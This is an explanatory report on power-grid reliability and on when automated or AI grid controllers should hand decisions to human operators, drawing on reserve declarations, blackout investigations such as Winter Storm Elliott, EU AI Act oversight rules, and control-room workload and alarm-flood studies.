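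In May 2026 the Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocate, argued in *ST PASA Replacement Project* that some level 2 declarations turn out to be unnecessary and cost customers substantial sums. It acknowledged that involuntary load shedding is a different kind of harm from a needless payment, and asked for settings as close to "risk-neutral" as possible.

A risk-neutral decision-maker minimises the average cost, which leads to a 50% threshold only if a missed shortage costs the same as a false alarm. If a missed shortage costs 19 times as much, the risk-neutral choice is 95%. The dispute would be easier to resolve if both sides put figures on the two costs.

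AEMO completed the wider review in July 2026. According to the *Consultation on ST PASA Replacement Project Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2026), the new guidelines should take effect on 31 March 2027, and planning is under way for a parallel run from November 2026. This would be a good opportunity to compare the declarations with what happens afterwards.

### A short-notice declaration on 13 January 2025

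Australia's rules require AEMO to report on the system every quarter, and its *NEM Lack of Reserve Framework Quarterly Reports* go back to 2018. The declarations are hard to judge because a forecast shortage that never arrives may have been a false alarm, or may have prompted companies to prevent it. Several days ahead, AEMO forecast level 2 in New South Wales for Monday 6 January 2025. WattClarity's *Forecasts moderate, for NSW on Monday 6th January 2025* (2025) reports that by that afternoon AEMO had cancelled even the remaining level 1 forecast. The cancellation alone doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong or the warning brought in more supply.

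Missed shortages are easier to count, and one occurred a week later, on 13 January. McArdle (2025), in *(Almost completely) out of the blue, an Actual LOR2 … in NSW*, reproduces the notice AEMO issued at 17:49. AEMO declared an actual level 2 condition in New South Wales from 17:30 and expected it to end at 18:00. The region needed 714 megawatts of reserve and had 560. AEMO asked for an immediate market response and warned that it might have to intervene. At 18:15 it lowered the condition to level 1.

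WattClarity's *About the short-notice ‘Actual LOR2’ condition for NSW* (2025) traces the forecasts that preceded the condition. They first showed Level 1 at 07:00 that day. At 14:00 the forecast of available generation fell by about 550 megawatts, of which about 490 came from coal plants in the state. The forecasts did not show Level 2 until 16:00, 90 minutes before the condition began. Demand was ordinary, at around 10,500 megawatts.

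The connection with Victoria could not carry power in either direction at the time. A reader commenting on McArdle's *The ‘N::N_MNYS_2’ constraint equation and the ‘Actual LOR2’ in NSW* attributes the network limit to a planned line outage.

The level 1 forecast left more than ten hours to act, but the level 2 forecast came too late to start a plant that needs two hours. The formal notice of the actual condition came 19 minutes after the condition began, so only very fast resources, such as batteries, could have responded before its expected end. AEMO seems to have managed without emergency help, since its *RERT Quarterly Report Q1 2025* (2025) records no use of short-notice reserves in that quarter.

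The uncertainty measure did not give an earlier warning. The forecast reserve must have stayed above both the largest contingency and the uncertainty measure until 16:00, or the software would have shown level 2. The model's inputs include the fuel mix but not the condition of individual power stations, so they gave little sign of trouble before the coal plants reduced their availability. Once a condition is actual rather than forecast, the guidelines define level 2 by the largest contingency alone.

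One surprise does not prove that the measure is badly calibrated, because some are expected at a 95% level. WattClarity's count for all regions in the second quarter of 2024 is better evidence. AEMO's forecasts had identified about 70% of the actual lack-of-reserve periods a day ahead and over 80% four hours ahead. Most of the periods were level 1. The count is strict, since a forecast for 17:30 is a miss if the shortage comes at 18:00. Even so, nearly a fifth of the periods may have come with less than four hours' warning, which is a lot for an operator who needs plants that are slow to start.

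### Fixed triggers and reserves based on past errors

The emergency standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) define a common scale of three energy emergency alerts for North America. At level 1, an operator has committed all its available generation and is concerned about keeping its required reserve. At level 2, it can no longer meet its expected needs and uses measures such as paying customers to use less power, but it still has its minimum reserve. At level 3, it can't maintain that minimum, and load shedding is imminent or in progress.

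In Texas, ERCOT bases these levels on fast-responding reserve. It declares level 1 when this reserve falls below 2,500 megawatts and is unlikely to recover within half an hour. The triggers for levels 2 and 3 are 2,000 and 1,500 megawatts.

Staff can check a fixed trigger against a meter, and everyone knows in advance what each level means. Because the trigger doesn't depend on a model that may be wrong, an operator under stress doesn't have to wonder whether a change of level reflects the grid or the statistics. But a trigger based on present reserve gives little lead time, and a threshold of 2,500 megawatts stays the same on a calm evening and before a storm. Such a trigger works best as the final alert, after forecasts have prompted people to prepare.

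The European Union's 2017 guideline on transmission system operation uses past forecast errors to determine how much reserve operators need to restore frequency after a disturbance. Together with slower replacement reserve, this reserve must cover shortfalls at least 99% of the time, based on at least a year of records. Operators must also hold enough to cover the largest single incident they plan for. Much like Australia's rule, the guideline combines a statistical requirement with a minimum based on a contingency, but it determines a quantity of reserve instead of triggering a warning.

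California's system operator does something similar over shorter periods. It uses quantile regression to estimate how far demand minus wind and solar output could differ from the forecast, then secures enough flexible capacity to cover most of that range.

Buying reserve applies the safe fallback from decision theory on a large scale. It handles routine errors without operators' attention, leaving them free to deal with the rest. But customers pay for the reserve every hour, including the many hours when it sits idle. Coverage of 99% also leaves about 88 hours a year when the reserve may be too small, and these are likely to cluster in unusual weather. Buying reserve therefore reduces the number of calls to an operator but can't eliminate them.

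### Buildings and data centres

AI controllers in buildings can usually fall back safely on the conventional software that ran the building before them, instead of calling an operator. Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known example. From 2016, an AI system recommended settings and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind let the software control the cooling directly, and described the safeguards in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

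Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded the low-confidence ones. The local control system then checked the chosen action against limits set by the data centre's staff. If something went wrong, control passed to the conventional rules. Staff could also leave AI mode at any time.

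So when confidence was low, the system first chose a more cautious action instead of calling an operator. A more serious problem made it switch to conventional control. This fallback was unlikely to fail and gave up only some of the energy savings, which averaged around 30% after several months. Calling a person about every doubtful action would have been far more burdensome, with a decision due every five minutes. People set the limits beforehand and could take over, but the system now made routine decisions without them.

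This arrangement suits cooling because temperatures change slowly and conventional settings are known to be safe. Engineers can connect AI to an ordinary office building in much the same way. The AI sends new temperature settings to the existing building-management system, which rejects any outside a fixed range and returns to its normal schedule if the AI stops sending them. The system alerts a technician only for an ordinary fault, such as a room that stays too hot.

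A fallback that is safe for each building may still be dangerous for the grid. Suppose 1,000 buildings are each reducing their demand by 0.2 megawatts on the hot evening in the city example. The heat is outside the AI's training data, so all of them return to their normal schedules at 18:30. Demand rises by 200 megawatts within minutes, just before the peak. Every controller has worked as designed, but the grid operator faces a forecast error without warning.

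The remedy is to alert the grid operator, or the company that manages the buildings as a group, before the controllers fall back. The controllers could also return to normal at different times. Either measure would require designers to treat simultaneous fallback as a contingency of known size and include it in the reserve calculation.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Software that detects a dangerous overload could fit this description. A controller that chooses which power plants to run might not, since the grid may need it to function. A program that only lowers a building's energy bill probably would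 not fit either.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and override it or stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

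These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists by field, including electricity supply.

The Act gives the operator the power to step in, but it sets no escalation threshold or minimum lead time. A controller could have a clear display, a stop button and a trained supervisor, and still request approval for the gas plant at 16:55. Whether such oversight counts as "effective" would depend on how regulators and courts interpret the word. To show that its oversight is effective, a provider could run drills and measure how often operators reach the right decision in the time the system leaves them.

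In North America, NERC's binding standards cover people and their responsibilities rather than AI specifically. Control rooms must staff real-time positions with certified operators who have the authority to act to keep the grid reliable. NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is advisory. A utility that installs an AI controller therefore remains responsible for the result and largely decides when the controller must escalate to an operator.

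## Investigations of days when forecasts failed

After a serious power failure, investigators use control-room logs, forecasts and phone records to work out who knew what and when. Their reports are the best evidence of whether a warning reached people while they could still act on it. One of the most detailed covers Winter Storm Elliott, which crossed the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. Grid operators had known for days that the cold was coming, but demand was far above forecast, power plants failed in record numbers and several operators had to shed load.

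### What operators expected from Winter Storm Elliott

The main account is *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint report by staff of the US federal energy regulator (FERC), NERC and NERC's regional bodies. The National Weather Service predicted the cold on 14 December, nine days before the worst of it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies Tennessee and parts of the surrounding states, recognised the threat the same day. On 19 December, forecasters at PJM, the largest American grid operator, told its control room to expect a blizzard and extreme cold.

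Operators then sent cold-weather alerts to power plant owners, who did not have to reply or confirm that their plants were ready. Most owners who used a checklist before winter did not repeat it before the storm. An operator could therefore count a plant as available even though no one had checked it recently.

PJM thought it had prepared cautiously for 23 December. It forecast a peak of 126,968 megawatts and called on more than 155,750 megawatts of capacity, a margin of about 29,000 megawatts, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023).

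### How far demand exceeded the forecasts

Demand in PJM's area reached about 136,000 megawatts that evening, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of PJM's review. The forecast was off by about 9,000 megawatts, or nearly 7% of actual demand.

Other operators made the same mistake. According to FERC and NERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023), a presentation of the inquiry's findings, the hardest-hit operators' day-ahead forecasts of peak demand were too low by a combined 17,773 megawatts for 23 December and 10,033 megawatts for 24 December. The worst day-ahead forecast was 11.6% too low, whereas many operators aim to be within 2–3%. Of the 64 forecasts that eight operators made for the two days, between one and four days ahead, only eight were too high.

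PJM's forecasts for the next morning improved only late in the day. Sotkiewicz (2023), in *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, a set of slides by a critic of PJM, lists successive forecasts for 08:00 on 24 December, when demand turned out to be 131,041 megawatts:

| Forecast made | Forecast demand (MW) | Forecast error (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 05:45 | 119,745 | 11,296 |
| 23 December, 11:45 | 119,837 | 11,204 |
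| 23 December, 17:45 | 120,177 | 10,864 |
| 23 December, 23:45 | 126,155 | 4,886 |
| 24 December, 05:45 | 129,244 | 1,797 |

The weather forecast was part of the problem. Temperatures in PJM's area fell by 16 degrees Celsius in 12 hours on 23 December, the sharpest drop in a decade, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. But operators who later reran their models with the actual temperatures still got demand wrong. Most of the models used only three years of data, which contained few or no very cold holiday weekends. The models predicted that the holiday would reduce demand, and it didn't. Many homes in the region also have heat pumps, which switch to much less efficient electric heating in severe cold.

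Sotkiewicz argues that PJM should have looked at the weather instead of the calendar. On 30 January 2014, which he offers as a comparably cold day, demand peaked at 136,437 megawatts, almost exactly the level of 23 December 2022. However, he chose that day after he knew the 2022 demand.

Two operators, Santee Cooper in South Carolina and the Kentucky utilities LG&E and KU, which run their grid jointly, added a margin to their forecasts to allow for error. This crude correction helped, and they had the lowest average errors for 24 December, but both still had to shed load during the storm.

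### Why lost power plants mattered more

At the worst point during the storm, failures had put 90,500 megawatts of generation in the eastern grid out of service. Frozen equipment caused 31% of the outages, and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused 24%. Owners attributed another 41% to mechanical or electrical faults, which also became more common as temperatures fell. Over three-quarters of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures that the plants should have withstood, according to their owners' documents.

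The total covers a larger area than the demand errors, so the two can be compared fairly only within a single operator's area. Between midnight and 18:00 on 23 December, PJM's unplanned outages from the three main causes rose by about 22,400 megawatts, while demand ended up about 9,200 megawatts above the day-ahead forecast. By this rough count, lost generation accounts for 70% of the combined 31,600 megawatts and the forecast error for 30%. PJM's margin of 29,000 megawatts could have absorbed either alone, but not both. PJM avoided load shedding by reducing exports, borrowing reserve from its neighbours and paying customers to use less.

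TVA's extreme winter scenario assumed a peak demand of 34,363 megawatts and 2,800 megawatts of unplanned outages. Actual demand peaked at 33,425 megawatts, within the scenario, but when TVA first shed load it had already lost about 6,500 megawatts of generation, more than twice what the scenario assumed.

The two causes are hard to separate completely, because a low forecast can itself lead to outages. Many gas plants had not bought fuel in advance, and by the time operators told them to run, there was none left to buy. A higher forecast on 22 December might have led operators to call some of these plants while gas was still available. Sotkiewicz's slides show that PJM ordered no extra plants on 22 December to add capacity for the next day. Before noon on 23 December, it ordered only about 660 megawatts for that purpose.

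PJM says it believed it already had enough generation. In a passage of its review that FERC and NERC quote, it says it relied on data from the plants' owners and often learned that a plant had failed only when the plant was due to start. In total, 186 of PJM's generating units failed to start.

### From the first failures to load shedding

TVA's plants began to fail shortly before 01:00 on 23 December. By 06:12 TVA had declared the highest level of energy emergency. Its staff obtained emergency power from four neighbours, which let them avoid disconnecting customers for about four hours. Then PJM had to halve the power it was sending because a line was overloaded, and at 10:31 TVA ordered load shedding for the first time in its history. It disconnected about 1,500 megawatts and began restoring supply a little over two hours later.

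That evening the shortage spread to Kentucky. LG&E and KU were importing 400 megawatts from PJM until PJM stopped the supply at 16:29 to protect its own customers. TVA supplied the same amount but needed it back by 18:00, and LG&E and KU disconnected over 300 megawatts of demand. Sotkiewicz faults PJM for continuing to export power while its own reserves were short. But those exports had helped TVA delay load shedding that morning, and cutting them helped cause load shedding in Kentucky.

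Early on 24 December, six operators were at the highest emergency level at the same time. TVA ordered another 1,500 megawatts of load shedding at 05:51 and doubled it 21 minutes later when it lost more imports. In the Carolinas, Duke Energy Progress first declared an emergency at 05:37 and began shedding load at 06:25. Across the eastern grid, operators disconnected more than 5,400 megawatts of load at different times, the most they had ever deliberately shed there.

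The disconnections probably prevented something worse. After PJM lost 1,400 megawatts in five minutes, the grid's frequency had fallen to 59.936 hertz at 04:25, slightly below the level at which operators are expected to respond. FERC and NERC concluded that the whole eastern grid appeared to have been at risk of instability.

PJM first estimated that its emergency measures had reduced demand by 7,400 megawatts, but later found that the figure was about 3,500. An automated controller that relied on the higher figure would have alerted operators too late.

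### What an escalation rule might have signalled

The investigators did not test escalation rules based on forecast uncertainty. What follows is reasoning from their figures and Sotkiewicz's, not a finding.

A rule that treats disagreement between successive forecasts as a warning would probably not have alerted operators at PJM. PJM's forecast for the evening of 23 December hardly changed between noon on 22 December and noon the next day, and was nearly 8% too low throughout. The rule might have worked better in Texas, where forecasts changed significantly from one run to the next before the storm, according to ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023). ERCOT staff also set aside one supplier's forecasts because they had not had time to test recent changes to the supplier's software, the supplier told S&P Global.

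A rule based on recent accuracy would also have suggested at first that the forecasts were reliable, since PJM's forecast of the daily peak missed its 3% target on only one day between 1 and 23 December. But the rule could have been very useful by the evening of 23 December, when demand was about 8.5% above that morning's forecast. A controller that raised the forecast for the next morning by the same percentage would have predicted about 130,400 megawatts roughly 13 hours ahead, within 700 megawatts of the actual figure. Such a close match is partly luck, but even half the correction would have been a clear reason to alert the operator.

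A detector of unfamiliar inputs could have raised an alert several days earlier, because one operator faced temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows. Staff already knew extreme cold was coming, so the alert would have helped only if it led them to hold more reserve or secure fuel.

Even with a perfectly calibrated demand forecast, a rule that compared only demand with PJM's margin would, correctly, not have triggered a handover to operators, because the demand error of 9,200 megawatts was less than a third of the margin. The controller would also have had to estimate plant failures, and it could have based that estimate on the cold spell of January 2014. Failures put 22% of PJM's generating capacity out of service then, compared with 24% during Elliott.

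PJM's winter assessment allowed only 16,500 megawatts for plant outages, or about 9% of capacity. It showed 16,233 megawatts to spare at a normal winter peak, and that peak was close to actual demand on 23 December. Using the 22% outage rate from 2014 instead adds about 25,500 megawatts of outages and turns the surplus into a shortfall of about 9,000 megawatts. This is a pessimistic case, because the assessment also assumed no wind or solar power and the loss of the largest single source, but it would still have justified an alert before the winter started.

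Other useful signals had nothing to do with demand. Gas prices at some trading points rose more than fivefold on the morning of 22 December. In Kentucky, the gas pressure at two power stations began to fall below the contracted level at 01:09 on 23 December, 12 hours before low pressure cost LG&E and KU about 900 megawatts. The table compares the lead times that several signals offered before load shedding:

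| Signal | When it appeared | Load shedding | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather outlook | 14 December, 15:00 | TVA, 23 December, 10:31 | Almost 9 days |
| Jump in gas prices | 22 December, morning | TVA, 23 December, 10:31 | About a day |
| Low gas pressure in Kentucky | 23 December, 01:09 | LG&E and KU, 23 December, 17:58 | Nearly 17 hours |
| First plant failures at TVA | 23 December, shortly before 01:00 | TVA, 23 December, 10:31 | Over 9 hours |
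| Duke Energy Progress declares an emergency | 24 December, 05:37 | Duke Energy Progress, 24 December, 06:25 | 48 minutes |

The early signals left time to buy fuel or warm up plants but did not show who would run short. The last signal was specific, but by then there was little to do except disconnect customers.

By the worst hours, outages had become a bigger problem than forecast uncertainty. PJM's forecast at 05:45 on 24 December was only 1.4% too low, but almost a quarter of its capacity was out of service. A controller that escalated only when the forecast was uncertain might have stopped escalating just as the operators were running out of options. It would also have needed to escalate when no good action remained, even if the forecast was accurate.

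FERC and NERC recommend a similarly broad approach. They found that operators' short-term plans usually allowed for the loss of one or two plants. They advise considering a wider range of outcomes several days ahead, including fuel shortages and problems at neighbouring operators.

### A tight evening in Britain

Britain avoided load shedding on the evening of 8 January 2025, when cold weather and little wind made supply tight. The evening before, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the British grid, had issued a notice asking for about 1,700 megawatts more supply between 16:00 and 19:00. The notice alerted the market, much like Australia's declarations, and gave power companies most of a day to respond. NESO also paid some gas plants thousands of pounds per megawatt-hour to run, many times the usual price.

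NESO said that supply never fell below expected demand and that its engineers still had other tools available. An independent analyst argued that the spare margin had been only a few hundred megawatts, but NESO rejected that calculation. Much of the dispute was about what to count as spare, particularly whether to include reserve an operator holds for contingencies.

The British notice came early enough for companies to act on it, and the problem did not grow as it did during Elliott, when thousands of plant failures followed the alerts. But this doesn't prove that the notice was necessary, because supply might have been sufficient without it, at a lower price.

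### When silence looked like safety

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. A joint American and Canadian task force found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had stopped working at about 14:14, and that the operators' screens did not show the failure. Over the next two hours, three of the company's main lines sagged into trees and disconnected without triggering an alarm.

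The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in good condition. Neighbouring operators phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff trusted their own screens more. The company's computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Shortly after 16:05 another major line disconnected, and within minutes the failure had spread across several states and into Ontario.

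Operators had enough time to act, since about an hour passed between the loss of the first of the three lines and the point when the blackout began to spread uncontrollably. The task force concluded that shedding about 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had the authority to do that, but they didn't know they needed to.

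Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a serious problem develops on 1% of afternoons and working alarms detect 90% of such problems. If no alarm sounds, an operator who assumes the alarms are working will put the risk at about 0.1%. But if the alarms have failed, their silence is no evidence and the risk is still 1%, ten times the operator's estimate.

The same could happen with an automated controller that escalates only when it detects a problem. To prevent this, the controller can send a regular signal that it is working, and a separate system can call the operator if the signal stops. That system has to check the whole path to the operator's screen, because a controller can work correctly while its messages fail to reach the operator.

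### When there is no time to hand over

South Australia lost all power on 28 September 2016, about 90 seconds after the failure began. Tornadoes had damaged several transmission lines, and each fault briefly lowered the voltage. AEMO's investigation found that nine wind farms then cut their output by 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds, because their settings limited how many voltage dips they would ride through in quick succession. AEMO had not known about those settings. More power flowed in from Victoria to replace the lost output, and the connection between the two states overloaded and disconnected. The frequency then fell too fast for automatic load shedding to prevent the blackout.

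No one could have taken over usefully in those 90 seconds. Operators could have acted earlier, while storm warnings were in force, by importing less from Victoria to leave spare capacity on the connection for a sudden loss of generation. But the forecast winds were weaker than those that hit the lines, and AEMO did not consider the simultaneous loss of several lines likely enough to prepare for. An uncertain weather forecast could have been a reason to ask an operator for a decision that afternoon, but only tests or better information from the wind farms' owners could have revealed the farms' settings.

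Official investigators traced the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 to a chain reaction in which excessive voltage caused generators to disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more of them. It was the first known blackout of this kind in Europe. Both countries' grids collapsed less than 30 seconds after the first large loss of generation, which occurred just before 12:33.

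In the half hour before the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed, operators saw power and voltage swing back and forth and acted to calm the swings. Some of those actions also raised the voltage. According to the Spanish government's investigation, staff had asked for another conventional plant in the south to help control voltage, but it needed more than an hour to start. A demand forecast would not have detected the problem, since the two countries had plenty of generation that day but too little equipment that could control voltage quickly.

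For failures like these, a controller has to hand decisions to operators when the grid is becoming vulnerable, before anything has gone wrong. Once the chain reaction starts, only automatic protection can respond fast enough, and people have to choose its settings in advance.

### What case investigations can and cannot show

Investigators can establish the order of events precisely, often to the minute in Elliott's case. They can also find problems that no one would have thought to simulate, such as computer staff in Ohio restarting the servers without asking whether the alarms had come back.

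These investigations are much less useful for showing how well a warning rule works in general, because they cover only days that ended badly or nearly did. If gas pressure drops below the contracted level 50 times each winter and causes a serious shortage once, an alert for every drop would mostly produce false alarms. The report on Elliott doesn't include a count of how often pressure dropped without causing a shortage. A rule that failed on 23 December may also have prevented several shortages in earlier years, on days that no one investigated because nothing went wrong.

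Hindsight makes this worse. Anyone who knows how the storm ended can pick the low gas pressure out of thousands of readings, but staff in Kentucky saw it in the middle of the night and had no reason to single it out. The table's list of signals has the same weakness. So does the 2014 precedent, because PJM could also have looked at cold spells in which far fewer plants failed.

Winter Storm Elliott was the fifth event in 11 years in which cold-weather plant failures endangered the American grid. In four of the five, some operators also under-forecast demand in the coldest periods. This is good evidence that plant failures and low demand forecasts tend to occur together in severe cold. But the five events were all selected for being serious, so we can't use them to estimate how likely both problems are in the next cold spell.

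To calculate that probability, researchers would need the forecasts, alerts and outages from every cold spell, including the uneventful ones. WattClarity's count of Australian declarations comes closer, but it also starts from the shortages that occurred. None of the operators in these control rooms were taking over from an AI controller. The investigations show how much time operators had and what information they lacked, but finding out whether they would have done better with an automated controller calling them would require studies of the operators themselves.

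## Studies of operators in grid control rooms

An automated controller may hand over a decision when the operator has little to do or is already dealing with several problems. Researchers have measured how hard grid staff work in both situations, and a few have observed staff using AI advice. These studies involve real staff, often doing their real jobs, but they provide little evidence on whether operators make better decisions than controllers.

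### Workload on ordinary shifts and in drills

In *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) studied cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires. They spent four days at the Brisbane control centre of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which funded the research. Only three operators took part: one with less than a year's experience, one with 15 years and one with nearly 30.

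Because a real emergency was unlikely during the visit, the researchers recorded simulated ones at a training course, and then recorded ordinary shifts. The newest operator took part in both. In the simulations she or he worked with the colleague who had 15 years' experience, and on the ordinary shifts with the one who had nearly 30.

After each session, the operators rated from 0 to 100 how much attention the work had required in up to eight respects, such as looking, listening and speaking. The average of these ratings is the workload score. Electrodes on their wrists recorded their heartbeats, because the time between beats varies less under strain. One operator in each session also wore glasses that tracked which of the workstation's seven screens he or she looked at.

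| Situation | Newest operator | Experienced colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Bushfire drill, routine start | 10 | 31 |
| Bushfire drill, fire reported near power lines | 53 | 80 |
| Bushfire drill, first line fails | 90 | 100 |
| Cyberattack drill, before discovery | 71 | 59 |
| Cyberattack drill, after discovery | 15 | 81 |
| Two ordinary afternoons | 80 and 80 | 69 and 65 |

The bushfire drill was the hardest. Fire cut the only two lines between the north and south of Tasmania, one after the other. The experienced operator rated the whole second half at 100 and said the workload was too high to do everything the situation required. An approval request at that point would compete with tasks the operator was already dropping.

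In the cyberattack drill, two operators worked in the same room. After they discovered the attack, one operator's score rose to 81 and the other's fell to 15, probably because one of them handled most of the response. A controller that tracked which operator was free could call that person, but the simulated attention budget treats the control room as one operator.

It is hard to measure from outside whether an operator has capacity to take on a decision. The newest operator rated the workload of ordinary afternoons at 80, higher than several phases of the emergency drills. The heartbeat data suggested less strain on those afternoons than in the drills, though Afzal and colleagues warn against comparing heartbeats across days. The two measures also disagreed within the bushfire drill, when the same operator's workload score fell to 10 during a round of safety checks while the heartbeat data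 pointed to rising strain. An automated controller that relied on either measure alone could hand over a decision at a bad time.

The cyberattack drill also gives a reason to doubt operator error rates estimated from drills. Its first phase was supposed to be normal work, but both operators gave that phase high scores, and the researchers think the operators were already looking for something wrong. Operators on a real night shift don't know that a problem is coming, so they probably notice trouble more slowly than they would in a drill. An error rate from drills is therefore likely to be too low.

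### What made the work harder

The workstation was about three metres wide, and operators arranged their software on it to suit normal work. But emergencies required different combinations of programs, often on distant screens. After the first line failed in the bushfire drill, the experienced operator spent around 40% of the time on the screen with the written procedure, turning to other screens to carry out each step. Dealing with the split between north and south required up to five programs.

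The procedures were Word documents in folders of hundreds, and operators had to find the right one by hand during the emergency. The program for entering network limits was slow, had small text and had no confirmation step, so operators had to be especially careful with it when they were most rushed.

Operators talked much more in emergencies than on normal shifts. They spent a lot of that time telling each other what they were doing, because the software didn't show them what their colleagues were working on. When the first reports of fire came in, the experienced operator's workload rose, but the heartbeat data suggested less strain. The researchers attributed this to either long experience or discussion with colleagues.

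An automated controller adds to the recent actions that the operator can't see. A good approval request would therefore list what the controller has already done and open the relevant diagram and procedure. Otherwise, in the city example, an operator with 30 minutes to decide on the gas plant might spend several minutes searching for this information. Afzal and colleagues similarly recommend linking alarms to the programs they concern and turning procedures into shared, interactive guides, but they did not test either change.

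The study's closest equivalent to a handover from an automated controller is the shift change, when the outgoing operator briefs the incoming one for five to ten minutes. On the first morning recorded, both incoming operators were catching up after five days off. The newest operator rated that session at 90 and the next day's, with only one night to catch up on, at 50. The more experienced operator's ratings were 83 and 84, so the pattern is far from certain. It is still plausible that the longer a controller has been running the grid alone, the more an operator has to learn before taking over.

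### Differences between operators

Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Control Room Operators’ Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, studied a larger group of 38 operators in four Australian control rooms that run distribution networks, the local lines that bring power to homes and businesses. The operators first took an online test of how well they recognised telling patterns, for example by finding the fault in a diagram of a substation. The researchers classed 14 of them as making more use of such cues and 24 as making less.

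The operators then wore a sensor above the right eyebrow during two 20-minute periods of an ordinary shift. It measured oxygen in a part of the brain involved in sustained attention, where a larger rise suggests more effort. In the group that used more cues, oxygen rose from its resting level by 1.1% in the first period and 1.0% in the second, compared with 2.2% in both periods in the other group. The comparison adjusts for how demanding the operators said their work was. Eye movements did not differ between the groups.

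The two groups had similar experience as network controllers, averaging 8.1 and 9.2 years, so seniority would be a poor guide to who has attention to spare. If the interpretation of the oxygen data is right, the same number of handoffs could be easy for one operator and tiring for another. But Sturman and colleagues did not measure how well anyone did the job, so their results don't show that the operators who used more cues would make better decisions when an automated controller handed over to them.

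Simulator training at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) comes closer to measuring performance. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes sessions with four utilities in the laboratory's simulated control centre. The trainer asked operators at intervals what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, then rated each answer from 1 to 5. These questions did not capture all of the operators' thinking, because operators moved quickly from understanding a problem to planning a response.

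For a new 12-hour course, the researchers plan to record which displays an operator opens after an event, such as the loss of a generator, and compare them with a recommended sequence. Suppose the recommended sequence is the alarm list, the line diagram, generation, voltage and reserve. An operator opens the alarm list, generation, the line diagram and the weather. She has opened three of the recommended displays and one extra, and missed two, so her score for content is

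3 / (3 + 1 + 2) = 50%

The order score is based only on the three displays that appear in both sequences. At most two of them are in the recommended order, so the score is 67%.

Researchers could use the same scores after a handover to see how an operator rebuilds her understanding of the grid. But the method assumes that one sequence is best, so an expert who recognises the problem and goes straight to the right display would lose points for the displays she skipped.

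### Alarm floods

A controller's alerts add to the alarms a control room already receives. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note on human factors in industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions in September 1998 killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms. The plant produced 300–400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident.

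Industrial control rooms usually take their alarm limits from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. ISA-18.2 treats about 150 alarms a day per operator as very likely to be acceptable and about 300 as the most that is manageable. EEMUA 191 gives similar figures for normal operation and adds limits for the ten minutes after a major disturbance, when fewer than 10 alarms should be manageable and more than 100 are definitely excessive.

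ISA-18.2 defines a flood as starting when an operator receives more than 10 alarms in ten minutes. If each alarm takes a minute to read, understand and act on, ten of them fill the whole period. The table converts the limits and some recorded rates to the same scale:

| Case | Alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| ISA-18.2, very likely acceptable | About 1 |
| ISA-18.2, most that is manageable | About 2 |
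| ISA-18.2, start of a flood | More than 10 |
| Australian gas plant, daily average | 2–3 |
| Australian gas plant, one incident | 120 |
| Sizewell power station, average without filtering | 45 |

The limits apply to one operator, while the plant figures may cover several. The gas plant's daily average was close to the manageable limit, yet operators ignored its alarms. A tolerable average is therefore not enough if most alarms don't merit a response or if they arrive all at once. ISA-18.2 also recommends that alarm floods take up less than 1% of the time, but that still allows about seven hours a month, and those hours are likely to include the emergencies.

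The Sizewell figure comes from Honeywell's *Synopsis*, a 1997 paper on the British nuclear power station. Engineers there had reduced the rate by grouping related alarms, downgrading some according to the state of the plant, and letting operators temporarily set aside alarms that kept repeating. Routine maintenance caused many of the alarms.

The numerical limits come mostly from experience in refineries, chemical plants and power stations, and experiments support them only loosely. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, asked people to pick out important alarms from a stream in which 2%, 6% or 10% were important. Their performance depended on how fast the alarms arrived, but not on the share that were important, which supports limiting the rate of alarms. But the slowest rate tested was one alarm every eight seconds, or 75 in ten minutes, which is far above the ISA-18.2 threshold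 for an alarm flood. The results therefore can't show whether the limit should be 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. They also don't show what happens when most alarms are important.

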